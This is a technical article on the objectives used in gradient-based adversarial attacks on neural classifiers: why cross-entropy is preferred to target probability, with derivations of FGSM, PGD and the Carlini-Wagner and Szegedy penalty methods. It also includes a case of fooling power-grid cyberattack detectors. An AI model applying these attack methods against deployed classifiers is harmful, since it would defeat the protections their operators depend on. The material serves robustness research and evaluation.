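# Cross-entropy in place of probability as the objective for finding adversarial inputs

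## Adversarial inputs and the objective of an attack

An adversarial input is an input that someone has found by search to make a trained neural network give an output its makers did not intend. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the numbers that encode a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the original was labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%.

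A search for adversarial inputs needs an objective, a function that scores each candidate input so that an algorithm can compare them. The obvious choice is the probability that the network gives to the output the attacker wants, but attackers mostly minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, called the cross-entropy. This change has a large effect on whether the search makes progress, even though the same input is best by either measure.

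Definitions of an adversarial input vary slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), limits adversarial examples to altered samples that stay similar to an original, which suits images. A broader definition includes any input found by search, and so covers text composed for a language model, which need not resemble any earlier text.

### Logits, softmax and labels

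Take an image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier with $K$ classes turns $x$ into $K$ raw scores, the logits $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_K$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest logit, $C(x) = \arg\max_i Z(x)_i$, which also has the highest probability because exponentiation preserves order. The notation comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). A language model does the same with tokens, the word fragments it produces one at a time, instead of classes.

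A targeted attack seeks an allowed input $x'$ with $C(x') = t$, where $t$ is a class the attacker has picked. An untargeted attack seeks any allowed input whose label differs from the correct one. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that an untargeted attack can succeed while doing little harm, for example by swapping Siberian huskies for Alaskan malamutes, which are separate classes in the ImageNet photograph collection. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result, so it makes sense to understand the targeted case first.

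An input is usually allowed if it is near the original. The common limit for images is the max norm, under which no entry of $x$ may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Other limits restrict the Euclidean length of the change or the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these limits exactly matches human perception of similarity.

### A condition without a slope

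An attacker with full knowledge of the network, a white-box attacker in the usual term, can compute gradients. The gradient of a function $L$ with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$, is a list of $n$ slopes. Each one gives the rate at which $L$ changes when one entry of $x$ changes while the other entries and all the network's weights stay fixed. (In training it is the other way round: the data stay fixed and the weights move.) Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients in training, yields all $n$ slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a small change $\rho$ the slopes predict the result, by an approximation that underlies the gradient-based attacks in *Foolbox* (2017), a paper on a software library for testing networks:

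$$L(x + \rho) \approx L(x) + \rho^{\top} \nabla_x L(x)$$

This works directly on images because pixel values can move by tiny amounts. Words cannot.

What the attacker actually wants is a yes or a no: the network outputs $t$, or it does not. As a function, that is

$$s(x') = 1 \text{ if } C(x') = t, \quad s(x') = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A gradient method cannot optimize $s$, because the gradient of $s$ is zero almost everywhere. Suppose one class has a strictly larger logit than all the others at $x'$. Logits change continuously with the input, so that class still has the largest logit after any small enough change. This makes $s$ constant around $x'$, so its gradient there is zero whether the target class's logit is just below the largest or far below it. The exceptions are inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. There $s$ can jump between 0 and 1, and it has no gradient at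 a jump.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) writes the untargeted goal as the maximisation of this kind of yes-or-no function and describes the usual solution, which is to replace the function with a smooth surrogate. A surrogate objective is a function that one optimises because the quantity of real interest is hard to optimise. Surrogates were used to train classifiers long before adversarial inputs were studied. Someone training a classifier would like to minimise the number of errors, but that number is also discontinuous, so they minimise the cross-entropy instead. An attack that uses gradients needs a function with a slope for the same reason, though some attacks don't use gradients. Wiyatno and colleagues list one that alters a single pixel with a genetic algorithm.

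There are three natural candidates for the objective of an attack. Suppose the target is the third of three classes, and a small change to the image moves the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

| Quantity | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success condition | $C(x') = t$ | no | no |
| Target probability, to be raised | $F(x')_t$ | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy of the target, to be lowered | $-\ln F(x')_t$ | 2.41 | 1.68 |
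| Margin of the target, to be raised | $Z(x')_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i$ | −2 | −1 |

All three surrogates measure progress even while the success condition is unmet. The margin is most directly linked to success, since it is positive when $t$ is the top class and negative when another class is. Cross-entropy, also called the negative log-likelihood, always means the negative natural logarithm of the probability of one fixed output here. When that output is a text, the attacker sums it over the tokens. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives built from these quantities and found that the choice matters a great deal.

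### Bowls and domes

How easily an algorithm can follow a surrogate depends partly on its shape. Draw the graph of a function of one variable and join any two points on it with a straight line. If the line never dips below the graph, wherever the two points lie, the function is convex, and a typical graph looks like a bowl. If the line never rises above the graph, the function is concave, like a dome. In symbols, $f$ is convex when

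$$f(\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b) \le \lambda f(a) + (1-\lambda) f(b)$$

for all $a$ and $b$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and concave when the inequality runs the other way. An S-shaped curve, which bends upward and then downward, is neither.

The shape of the function matters because a gradient only describes the slope at the current point. On a convex, bowl-shaped curve, any point with zero slope is a lowest point of the whole curve, so an algorithm that keeps stepping downhill cannot settle in the wrong place. On a curve with several dips, the algorithm ends in whichever dip lies below the starting point, and the slope there doesn't show whether another dip is deeper. Maximizing a dome-shaped function is equivalent to minimizing a bowl-shaped one. Convexity doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. The function $e^{-x}$ is convex, but its slope is almost zero when $x$ is large, so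 steps proportional to the slope are tiny.

### The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues

The first people to report adversarial examples in deep image classifiers also set the pattern for the objective. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the smallest change $r$ that gives an image $x$ a chosen label $l$. With $f(x)$ for the label that the network assigns, the problem is

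$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l \text{ and } x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second constraint merely keeps the $m$ pixel values in range. The first is the yes-or-no condition again, with all its trouble. Szegedy and colleagues took it out of the constraints and put a continuous loss into the objective:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to } x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

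For a softmax network the loss is typically the cross-entropy of $l$. The number $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. When $c$ is large, the minimiser barely alters the image, which keeps its old label. When $c$ is small, the loss can fall freely and the network assigns the label $l$, but the change is more visible. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and varied $c$ in search of a solution with $f(x+r) = l$. The loss thus guided the optimisation, and the yes-or-no condition was used to test the result.

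The paper describes a search for the minimum $c$ that works, but $c$ multiplies the size of the change, so the closest image should come from the largest $c$ that still works. Carlini and Wagner later attached the constant to the loss term instead, which makes it sensible to look for the smallest working value. Their attack otherwise has much the same form. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the only difference between the two formulations is that a margin replaces the cross-entropy.

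Szegedy and colleagues noted that their penalty method would give the exact solution if the loss were convex, but gives an approximation for neural networks, which are not convex in general. If the loss is convex in the input, then so is the sum of the loss and $c\,|r|$, and a descent algorithm can find its global minimum. Varying $c$ then gives the best trade-offs between a small change and a low loss. (This is clearest with two classes, where the label flips at one fixed value of the loss.) If the loss is not convex, the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. Some of the best trade-offs may also not minimise the sum for any value of $c$, so even a perfect optimiser would miss them.

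For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues used this approximation to find a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. On handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The distances found by approximate minimisation are upper bounds, because a closer adversarial input may exist.

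### The sign step and projected gradient descent

Running L-BFGS again and again for different values of $c$ is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the whole search with a single step along the gradient of the training loss $J$, taken at the correct label $y$. Their fast gradient sign method sets

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

The sign comes from the max norm, which limits each entry of the input separately. Under the linear approximation, a change $\rho$ raises the loss by $\sum_k \rho_k g_k$, where $g$ is the gradient. Each term involves one entry, which may move by at most $\varepsilon$, so the best choice is to move every entry by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon \sum_k |g_k|$, which equals $\varepsilon m n$ if the input has $n$ entries and the average of $|g_k|$ is $m$. This increase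 grows with $n$ even though no entry changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so a change too small to see can have a large effect on the output.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the step is the most damaging one that the limit permits. For a deep network, its effectiveness depends on how accurate the linear approximation is over a distance of $\varepsilon$, and it was accurate enough for many networks of the time. On handwritten digits, one such step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and to 89.4% for a deeper network.

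A sign step discards the size of each slope, so an entry with a slope of one millionth moves as far as an entry with a slope of one hundred. An entry whose slope is exactly zero does not move, so taking signs does not make the yes-or-no condition usable as an objective.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps, computes a fresh gradient before each one and returns to the set of allowed inputs after it. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the input after step $k+1$ is

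$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set by the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm the projection is simple clipping: each entry goes back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to within the valid range of pixel values. For a targeted attack the attacker puts $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss of the wanted class falls. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs.

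PGD can use any objective that has a gradient, so the target probability or the margin could replace the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein (2020) define PGD in this general form in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They report that the version with cross-entropy was the most popular white-box attack at the time.

An untargeted attack of this kind maximizes a function that is not concave, so it could end at a poor local maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set and ran it until the cross-entropy stopped rising. They found many distinct local maxima, far apart from one another, but for any one image and network the cross-entropy was very similar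 at all of them, so it mattered little which one a run reached. They acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist that no gradient-based method can find.

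## Why the probability of the target is hard to climb

Unlike the yes-or-no condition, the target probability has a slope that an attacker can follow. A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows why attackers still avoid it. The classifier has two classes and computes a single number from the image, $z = w^\top x + b$, in which the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ stay fixed once training is over. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this number into the probability of the target class:

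$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

This is softmax with two classes, where $z$ is the target's logit minus the other logit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Slope and curvature in a linear model

The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, and the gradient of $z$ with respect to $x$ is $w$. By the chain rule,

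$$\nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,w.$$

To get the curvature, differentiate once more. The factor $p(1-p)$ changes at the rate $1-2p$ as $p$ changes, and $p$ itself has the gradient above, so the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla_x^2 p = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,w w^\top.$$

Along any direction $v$ the curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)(w^\top v)^2$. The other factors are never negative, so the sign depends only on $1-2p$. The probability is convex where it is below one half and concave where it is above, so it is neither over the whole input space. For example, at $z = -4$, $-2$ and $0$ the probabilities are 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5, and the middle value is below the average of the outer two, 0.259. At $z = 0$, $2$ and $4$ they are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982, and the middle value is above the average of the outer two, 0.741.

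A function is easier to maximise if it is dome-shaped. With two classes, $p$ is bowl-shaped below one half, and the attack succeeds as soon as $p$ passes one half, so the entire search takes place on the bowl-shaped part. This can mislead an algorithm that uses curvature. Newton's method uses slope and curvature to estimate where the slope is zero and jumps there, but on a bowl that point is the bottom. When $p$ is small, each Newton step lowers $z$ by about 1, which moves it away from the target. *AGGLIO* (2021), a paper on optimising functions that are convex only locally, gives a bound of about 0.1 on the size of the curvature factor $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. This factor shrinks to zero together with the slope as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

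### Flat regions and false peaks

A non-concave function can have false peaks, points that are higher than everything around them but lower than the best point. It can also have flat regions, where the gradient points the right way but is almost zero. A function can have either problem without the other, though people often confuse them.

The linear model has no false peaks (local maxima that aren't the highest point), because the gradient of the probability is a positive multiple of $w$ at every input, so moving in the direction $w$ always raises the probability. All the difficulty comes from the gradient's factor $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4 and is almost 0 when the probability is very near 0 or 1, a state called saturation. The table shows how much this slows the climb when $w$ has length 1 and the length of each step equals the slope.

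| Starting $z$ | Probability $p$ | Slope $p(1-p)$ | Steps until $p$ reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 12 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | about 160 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |
| −14 | 0.00000083 | 0.00000083 | about 1.2 million |

For small $p$ the number of steps is close to $1/p$, and about half of them are needed just to double the starting probability. Multiplying every step by a large constant reduces the number of steps, but a constant that moves $z$ by 1 at the starting probability in the last row would move it by 300,000 near $p = 1/2$. A step that large still goes in the right direction in the linear model, but in a deep network it moves the input far outside the region where the gradient is accurate.

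Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Beyond Convexity*, studied functions with plateaus and cliffs like these. They focused on quasi-convex functions, on which a step against the gradient always heads towards the lowest point, however small the gradient is. Equivalently, the points at or below any given height form a convex set. For maximisation, the points at or above any given height should form a convex set instead. The linear model meets this condition, because the inputs with $p \ge c$ are all those on one side of a flat boundary.

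To handle plateaus, they divide the gradient by its length, so that every step has the same length. They prove that this method comes within any chosen tolerance of the minimum of a quasi-convex function, provided the function doesn't change too sharply near the minimum. The number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. They find it intuitive that one should ignore the gradient's size on a plateau, but more surprising that its direction alone is enough.

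They also show that the guarantee holds for some functions that are not quasi-convex. The sum of two sigmoids, $\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2)$, has no spurious local minimum, but it is not quasi-convex because two points where it equals about 1.14 have a midpoint where it equals 1.33. Steps of equal length still reach its minimum.

The sign step also ignores the gradient's size. It moves the input of the linear model by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ whether the target probability is one in ten or one in a billion, so in exact arithmetic the flat region doesn't slow it. Goodfellow and colleagues used such a step on a deep network, with a class probability as the objective. They started from random noise, took one step that raised the probability of a chosen class, and counted a success if the network then gave that class at least 50%. On small colour photographs with ten classes, this worked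 75.3% of the time on average and 24.7% of the time for the hardest class, airplanes. So the probability can be a usable objective when the step ignores the size of its gradient. Computer arithmetic limits this, because in a very confident network the gradient can become too small for a standard 32-bit number, as Katzir and Elovici (2019) explain in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*.

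False peaks come from the network underneath. In a deep network $z$ is no longer a linear function of the input, and it need not be concave either. Two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which output $\max(0, u)$ for an input $u$, are enough to build an example with a single input variable:

$$z(x) = -6 + 2x - 3\max(0, x-1) + 9\max(0, x-2)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 3, the target probability rises from 0.002 to 0.018 at $x = 1$, falls to 0.007 at $x = 2$ and then climbs to 0.95. An attack that starts at 0 and takes short uphill steps stops at $x = 1$, or hovers around it if the steps are all the same length. Replacing the probability with its logarithm would not help, because the logarithm peaks at the same inputs.

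False peaks do more harm in some networks than in others. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima of nearly equal height, which would make false peaks mostly harmless. Carlini and Wagner guarded against them by starting their search from several random points near the original image. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives the clearest example of harm. It examines training methods proposed as defences. Two of them, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, distorted the loss as a function of the input so badly that PGD with its default settings often failed. PGD did find adversarial inputs after many random restarts and a thorough search over its settings, so the networks were not actually robust.

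### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, write $z_i$ for the logits and $p_i$ for the softmax probabilities. Differentiating the softmax formula for $p_t$ gives $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the target's own logit and $-p_t p_j$ for the logit of any other class $j$. If $e_t$ is the vector with 1 at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of all the probabilities, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z\, p_t = p_t\,(e_t - p).$$

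The vector in brackets raises the target's logit and lowers the others, each in proportion to its current probability. Its length is between $1 - p_t$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_t)$, so for an unlikely target the gradient shrinks in proportion to $p_t$. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the gradient is about (−0.060, −0.022, 0.082). If the third logit is −10, $p_t$ falls to 0.0000045, and the largest entry of the gradient falls to the same value.

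To get the gradient with respect to the image, apply the chain rule again:

$$\nabla_x\, p_t = p_t\left(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j\right)$$

If one rival class $r$ has nearly all the probability, the bracket is close to $\nabla_x (z_t - z_r)$. The expression then reduces to the two-class formula, with the gradient of the logit difference in place of $w$.

The rule about one half holds in some directions but not all. If only the target's logit changes, the target's probability is still a sigmoid, convex below one half and concave above. But if two rivals have equal logits, raising either one and lowering the other by the same amount reduces the target's probability, so the probability is concave in that direction even when it is tiny.

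The same gradient appears in reinforcement learning. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied an agent that picks an action with softmax probabilities and collects a reward. If action $t$ gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, the expected reward is $p_t$, and their gradient reduces to $p_t(e_t - p)$. They show that expected reward can be non-concave in the logits, and prove that the length of its gradient is at least the probability of the best action times the shortfall in expected reward. They also give a small example in which the shortfall stays above one half while the gradient shrinks towards zero along with the best action's probability, so the probability cannot be dropped from the bound.

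Even so, they prove that gradient ascent on the logits eventually finds the best action from any starting point. After $k$ steps the shortfall is at most $1/(c^2 k)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has along the way. If that probability starts at one in a million, the bound is useless for the first trillion steps. But the bound is a worst case. When only one action has a reward, the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/c$, as in the table above.

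An attacker controls only the input, from which the network computes the logits. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which adds flat regions but no false peaks, for any number of classes. This is because $p_t$ is at least $c$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{z_j - z_t} \le 1/c$, and the sum is a convex function of the logits, so the logits that satisfy the condition form a convex set. False peaks can therefore arise only where the network computes the logits from the input. Softmax also preserves the order of the logits, so an attacker can leave it out and compare the target with a rival on logits alone, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) recommends for checking networks with linear optimisation.

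How flat the target's probability is at the start depends on which class the attacker wants. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) examined the gap between the highest logit and the others on several image datasets. Gaps near zero were fairly common for the runner-up and increasingly rare for classes further down the ranking. An untargeted attack can often settle for the runner-up, whose probability may have a reasonable slope from the start. A targeted attack on an arbitrary class usually starts with a larger gap and a flatter slope.

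### Measurements along a straight line

Carlini and Wagner tested whether real networks behave like the linear model. They built adversarial images from the first 1,000 test images in each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They then recorded the target's logit along the straight line from each clean image $x$ to its adversarial version $x'$. The logit was close to linear in the distance travelled, with a correlation above 0.9. They conclude that the target probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the sigmoid.

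The conclusion needs a little more than they report. The target probability can be written exactly as

$$p_t = \sigma\left(z_t - \ln \sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j}\right),$$

so the curve is logistic if the whole expression in brackets is linear, including the part that belongs to the other classes. A correlation of 0.9 also leaves room for some bending. The curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line.

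Other experiments support the view that logits change roughly linearly over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits of a digit classifier as they moved one image along its sign-step direction, and found them clearly piecewise linear. Cubuk and colleagues used the slopes of the logits at each clean digit to predict how large a change would alter its label. Their predictions were accurate when the required change was small and less accurate when it was large.

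*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that divides a line through the input space into the exact pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many such pieces, and Sotoudeh and Thakur rejected the assumption of linearity behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. This doesn't contradict the high correlation, because a chain of short pieces with slightly different slopes can be close to linear overall. But the gradient at the clean image need not match the average slope of the path.

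If the probability follows a logistic curve, its slope should be tiny at the clean image and large near the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, around the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. They attribute these figures to an objective called $f_1$, whose gradient they say is identical to that of the target probability. But in their list of objectives, $f_1$ is the cross-entropy, and $f_4$ is the one based on the target probability. The label is probably a mistake, because cross-entropy is steep where the target probability is small, and they measured a tiny gradient there.

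The figures also give a rough estimate of the target probability at the clean image, where the attacks began. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, a slope of 1/2 means the logit difference changes by at least 2 per unit of distance. If it changed about as fast at the clean image, the target probability there was at most about one in two million, even lower than in the last row of the table.

The penalty method has particular trouble with a slope that grows half a million times over during the search. In Carlini and Wagner's version, where the constant $c$ multiplies the loss, the search leaves the clean image only if $c$ is larger than about one divided by the slope there. That threshold is $2^{20}$, or roughly a million. They tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, and the average for $f_4$ was $10^6$, in line with this estimate. Once the image has moved a little, the slope grows exponentially,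 and the same constant makes the loss term far larger than the distance term. The search then moves in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest and ends at an image further from the original than necessary. Steps of equal length don't fix this, because they rescale the two terms together and leave the imbalance unchanged.

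## What taking the logarithm changes and what it leaves the same

Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy turns a quotient into a difference:

$$-\ln p_t = \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - z_t$$

When one class dominates, the first term, the log-sum-exp, is slightly larger than the largest logit, so the cross-entropy for an unlikely target is close to the largest logit minus the target's logit. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and −10 and the third class is the target, the cross-entropy is 12.3. Raising the target's logit to −9 lowers the cross-entropy by almost exactly 1 but raises the target's probability by only 0.000008.

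The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_z(-\ln p_t) = p - e_t.$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is about (0.67, 0.24, −0.91). If the third logit is −10, the gradient is about (0.73, 0.27, −1.00), while the largest entry in the gradient of the probability is only 0.0000045. The gradient of the probability is the same vector, up to sign, multiplied by $p_t$, and taking the logarithm removes that factor. The remaining vector approaches zero only when the target's probability is close to 1, and by then the attack has already succeeded.

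Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla_z^2(-\ln p_t) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The target doesn't appear, because $z_t$ enters the cross-entropy as a linear term, which has no curvature. Along any direction $v$ the curvature is

$$v^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)v = \sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2.$$

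This is the variance of a random number that equals $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. A variance is never negative, so the cross-entropy is convex in the logits. It is flat only along the direction that adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

### From the logits to the input

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits. In a linear model the logits are $z = Wx + b$, so the loss is also convex in the input, which the attacker changes. A targeted attack that minimises cross-entropy on such a model, with a limit on the max norm or Euclidean length of the perturbation, is therefore a convex problem. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues is then exact in the sense they described.

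A ReLU network behaves like a linear model over small regions of the input space. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, record which hidden units are active at an input and group together all the inputs that share this pattern. Within one group the logits are exactly linear:

$$z(x + \Delta) = z(x) + J\Delta,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the gradient of each logit as a row. Each group is an intersection of half-spaces and so is itself convex. Cross-entropy is convex inside it, with Hessian $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$.

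This property holds only within the region. The small network from the discussion of false peaks has three linear pieces between 0 and 3. The cross-entropy of its target is 6.00 at $x=0$, 4.02 at $x=1$, 5.01 at $x=2$ and 0.05 at $x=3$. It is convex on each piece, yet it has a false minimum at $x=1$. The slope increases at $x=1$, which convexity allows, but at $x=2$ it drops abruptly from about +1 to about −8, which breaks convexity.

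How far an attack can move an image before such corners matter depends on how the network was trained. Roth and colleagues compared convolutional networks on small colour photographs. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has altered, made the regions around real images considerably larger. It also kept the linear approximation accurate over the whole distance the attack could cover in training, while the ordinarily trained network departed from linearity at a much shorter distance. Cross-entropy should therefore be closer to convex around an image in an adversarially trained network, though Roth and colleagues did not measure its convexity.

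For a network with smooth activations, the Hessian with respect to the input has two parts:

$$\nabla_x^2(-\ln p_t) = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_i \left(p_i - [i=t]\right)\nabla_x^2 z_i,$$

where $[i=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for the other classes. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, present as an approximation of the Hessian. It is never negative along any direction. The second part contains the curvature of the network itself and can have either sign.

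At the start of a targeted attack, the first part is often tiny. If one rival class has nearly all the probability, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is almost zero, and the loss is nearly the difference between that class's logit and the target's. The logarithm has removed only the curvature that softmax added, so any curvature the network gives to that difference remains.

### The same direction and the same optima

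By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \ln p_t = \frac{\nabla_x p_t}{p_t}.$$

Softmax probabilities are always positive, so the gradients of the probability and its logarithm point in the same direction and are zero at the same inputs. The logarithm is also strictly increasing, so it never changes which of two inputs scores higher. The local maxima of the probability are therefore exactly the local minima of the cross-entropy, even when the allowed inputs are restricted.

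A second differentiation shows where the gain in shape comes from:

$$\nabla_x^2 \ln p_t = \frac{\nabla_x^2 p_t}{p_t} - \frac{\nabla_x p_t\,(\nabla_x p_t)^\top}{p_t^2}$$

The subtracted term acts only along the gradient. Perpendicular to the gradient, the logarithm multiplies the curvature by $1/p_t$, which cannot change its sign. Where the gradient is zero, the subtracted term vanishes, so the logarithm preserves peaks and saddle points.

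For some attacks the two objectives are completely interchangeable. Roth and colleagues write the PGD step for a general norm. If the limit on the change uses the $r$-norm, and $q$ is the number with $1/r + 1/q = 1$, the step follows the direction

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The max norm has $q = 1$, and the formula reduces to the sign step. The Euclidean norm has $q = 2$, which gives the gradient divided by its length. Multiplying $g$ by a positive number $c$ puts a factor of $c^{q-1}$ in both the numerator and the denominator, and the direction stays the same.

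If two attackers start from the same input with the same step lengths, one raising $p_t$ and the other lowering $-\ln p_t$, their first steps and the projections that follow are identical. They therefore reach the same input, and the same argument applies to every later step. Rules that only compare scores, such as keeping the best input so far, also give the same results.

This applies to ordinary PGD against a single class if it uses no momentum and the arithmetic is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues took single sign steps from random noise, using a class probability as the objective. Those steps would have succeeded exactly as often with cross-entropy.

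### The margin in a two-class model

With two classes, the margin is the logit difference $z$ inside the sigmoid, so the gradients of all three objectives are positive or negative multiples of $\nabla_x z$.

Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, used this identity to check whether another objective would have made their attack do more damage. They had attacked two support vector machines that detect cyberattacks on power grids. A support vector machine computes a decision value $f$ from an input's similarity to training examples and chooses a label by the sign of $f$. One detector measured similarity with a simulated quantum circuit and the other with a standard classical function, the radial basis function. The attack used PGD with sign steps to raise the cross-entropy of the correct label.

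For a correct label $y$ of 0 or 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sigma(f) - y = -(2y-1)\,|\sigma(f) - y|.$$

The margin of the correct label is $(2y-1)f$, and its derivative with respect to $f$ is $2y-1$. The derivative of the cross-entropy is $\sigma(f)-y$, which has the opposite sign, so raising the cross-entropy and lowering the margin push $f$ in the same direction. The magnitude of the cross-entropy's derivative, $|\sigma(f)-y|$, is the probability of the wrong label, and a sign step discards it.

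The measurements agreed with the algebra. The signs of the two gradients matched in every component on both detectors. Under either objective, the quantum detector's macro-F1 (the average over both classes of a score that combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.56 to 0.033, and the classical detector's fell from about 0.59 to 0.401. A third objective, which made inputs less similar to the training examples the detector relies on, left the scores at 0.501 and 0.415, respectively. It is not a function of $f$ alone, so the identity doesn't apply to it.

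The equivalence fails if the factor becomes so small that the computer stores it as zero. Islam and Shihavuddin found that the factor was within one millionth of zero for at most 0.2% of points. The largest absolute decision values were 18.4 and 9.24. For correctly classified points, these correspond to probabilities of about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$ for the wrong label. If steps are proportional to the gradient, such points would barely move under cross-entropy but would not be slowed under the margin.

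With three or more classes, the gradients of the cross-entropy and the negative margin can point in different directions. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the third class is the target, the gradient of the cross-entropy is (0.67, 0.24, −0.91), but the gradient of the negative margin is (1, 0, −1), which leaves out the second class. The gradients of the probability and its logarithm still point in the same direction, because taking the logarithm only rescales the gradient by a positive factor, however many classes there are.

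### Is cross-entropy smoother?

Cross-entropy is no smoother than the probability in the usual mathematical sense, though people often give greater smoothness as the reason for using it. Softmax is infinitely differentiable, so the probability is as smooth a function of the logits as its logarithm. If the network has ReLU units, both objectives have corners at the borders of the same regions.

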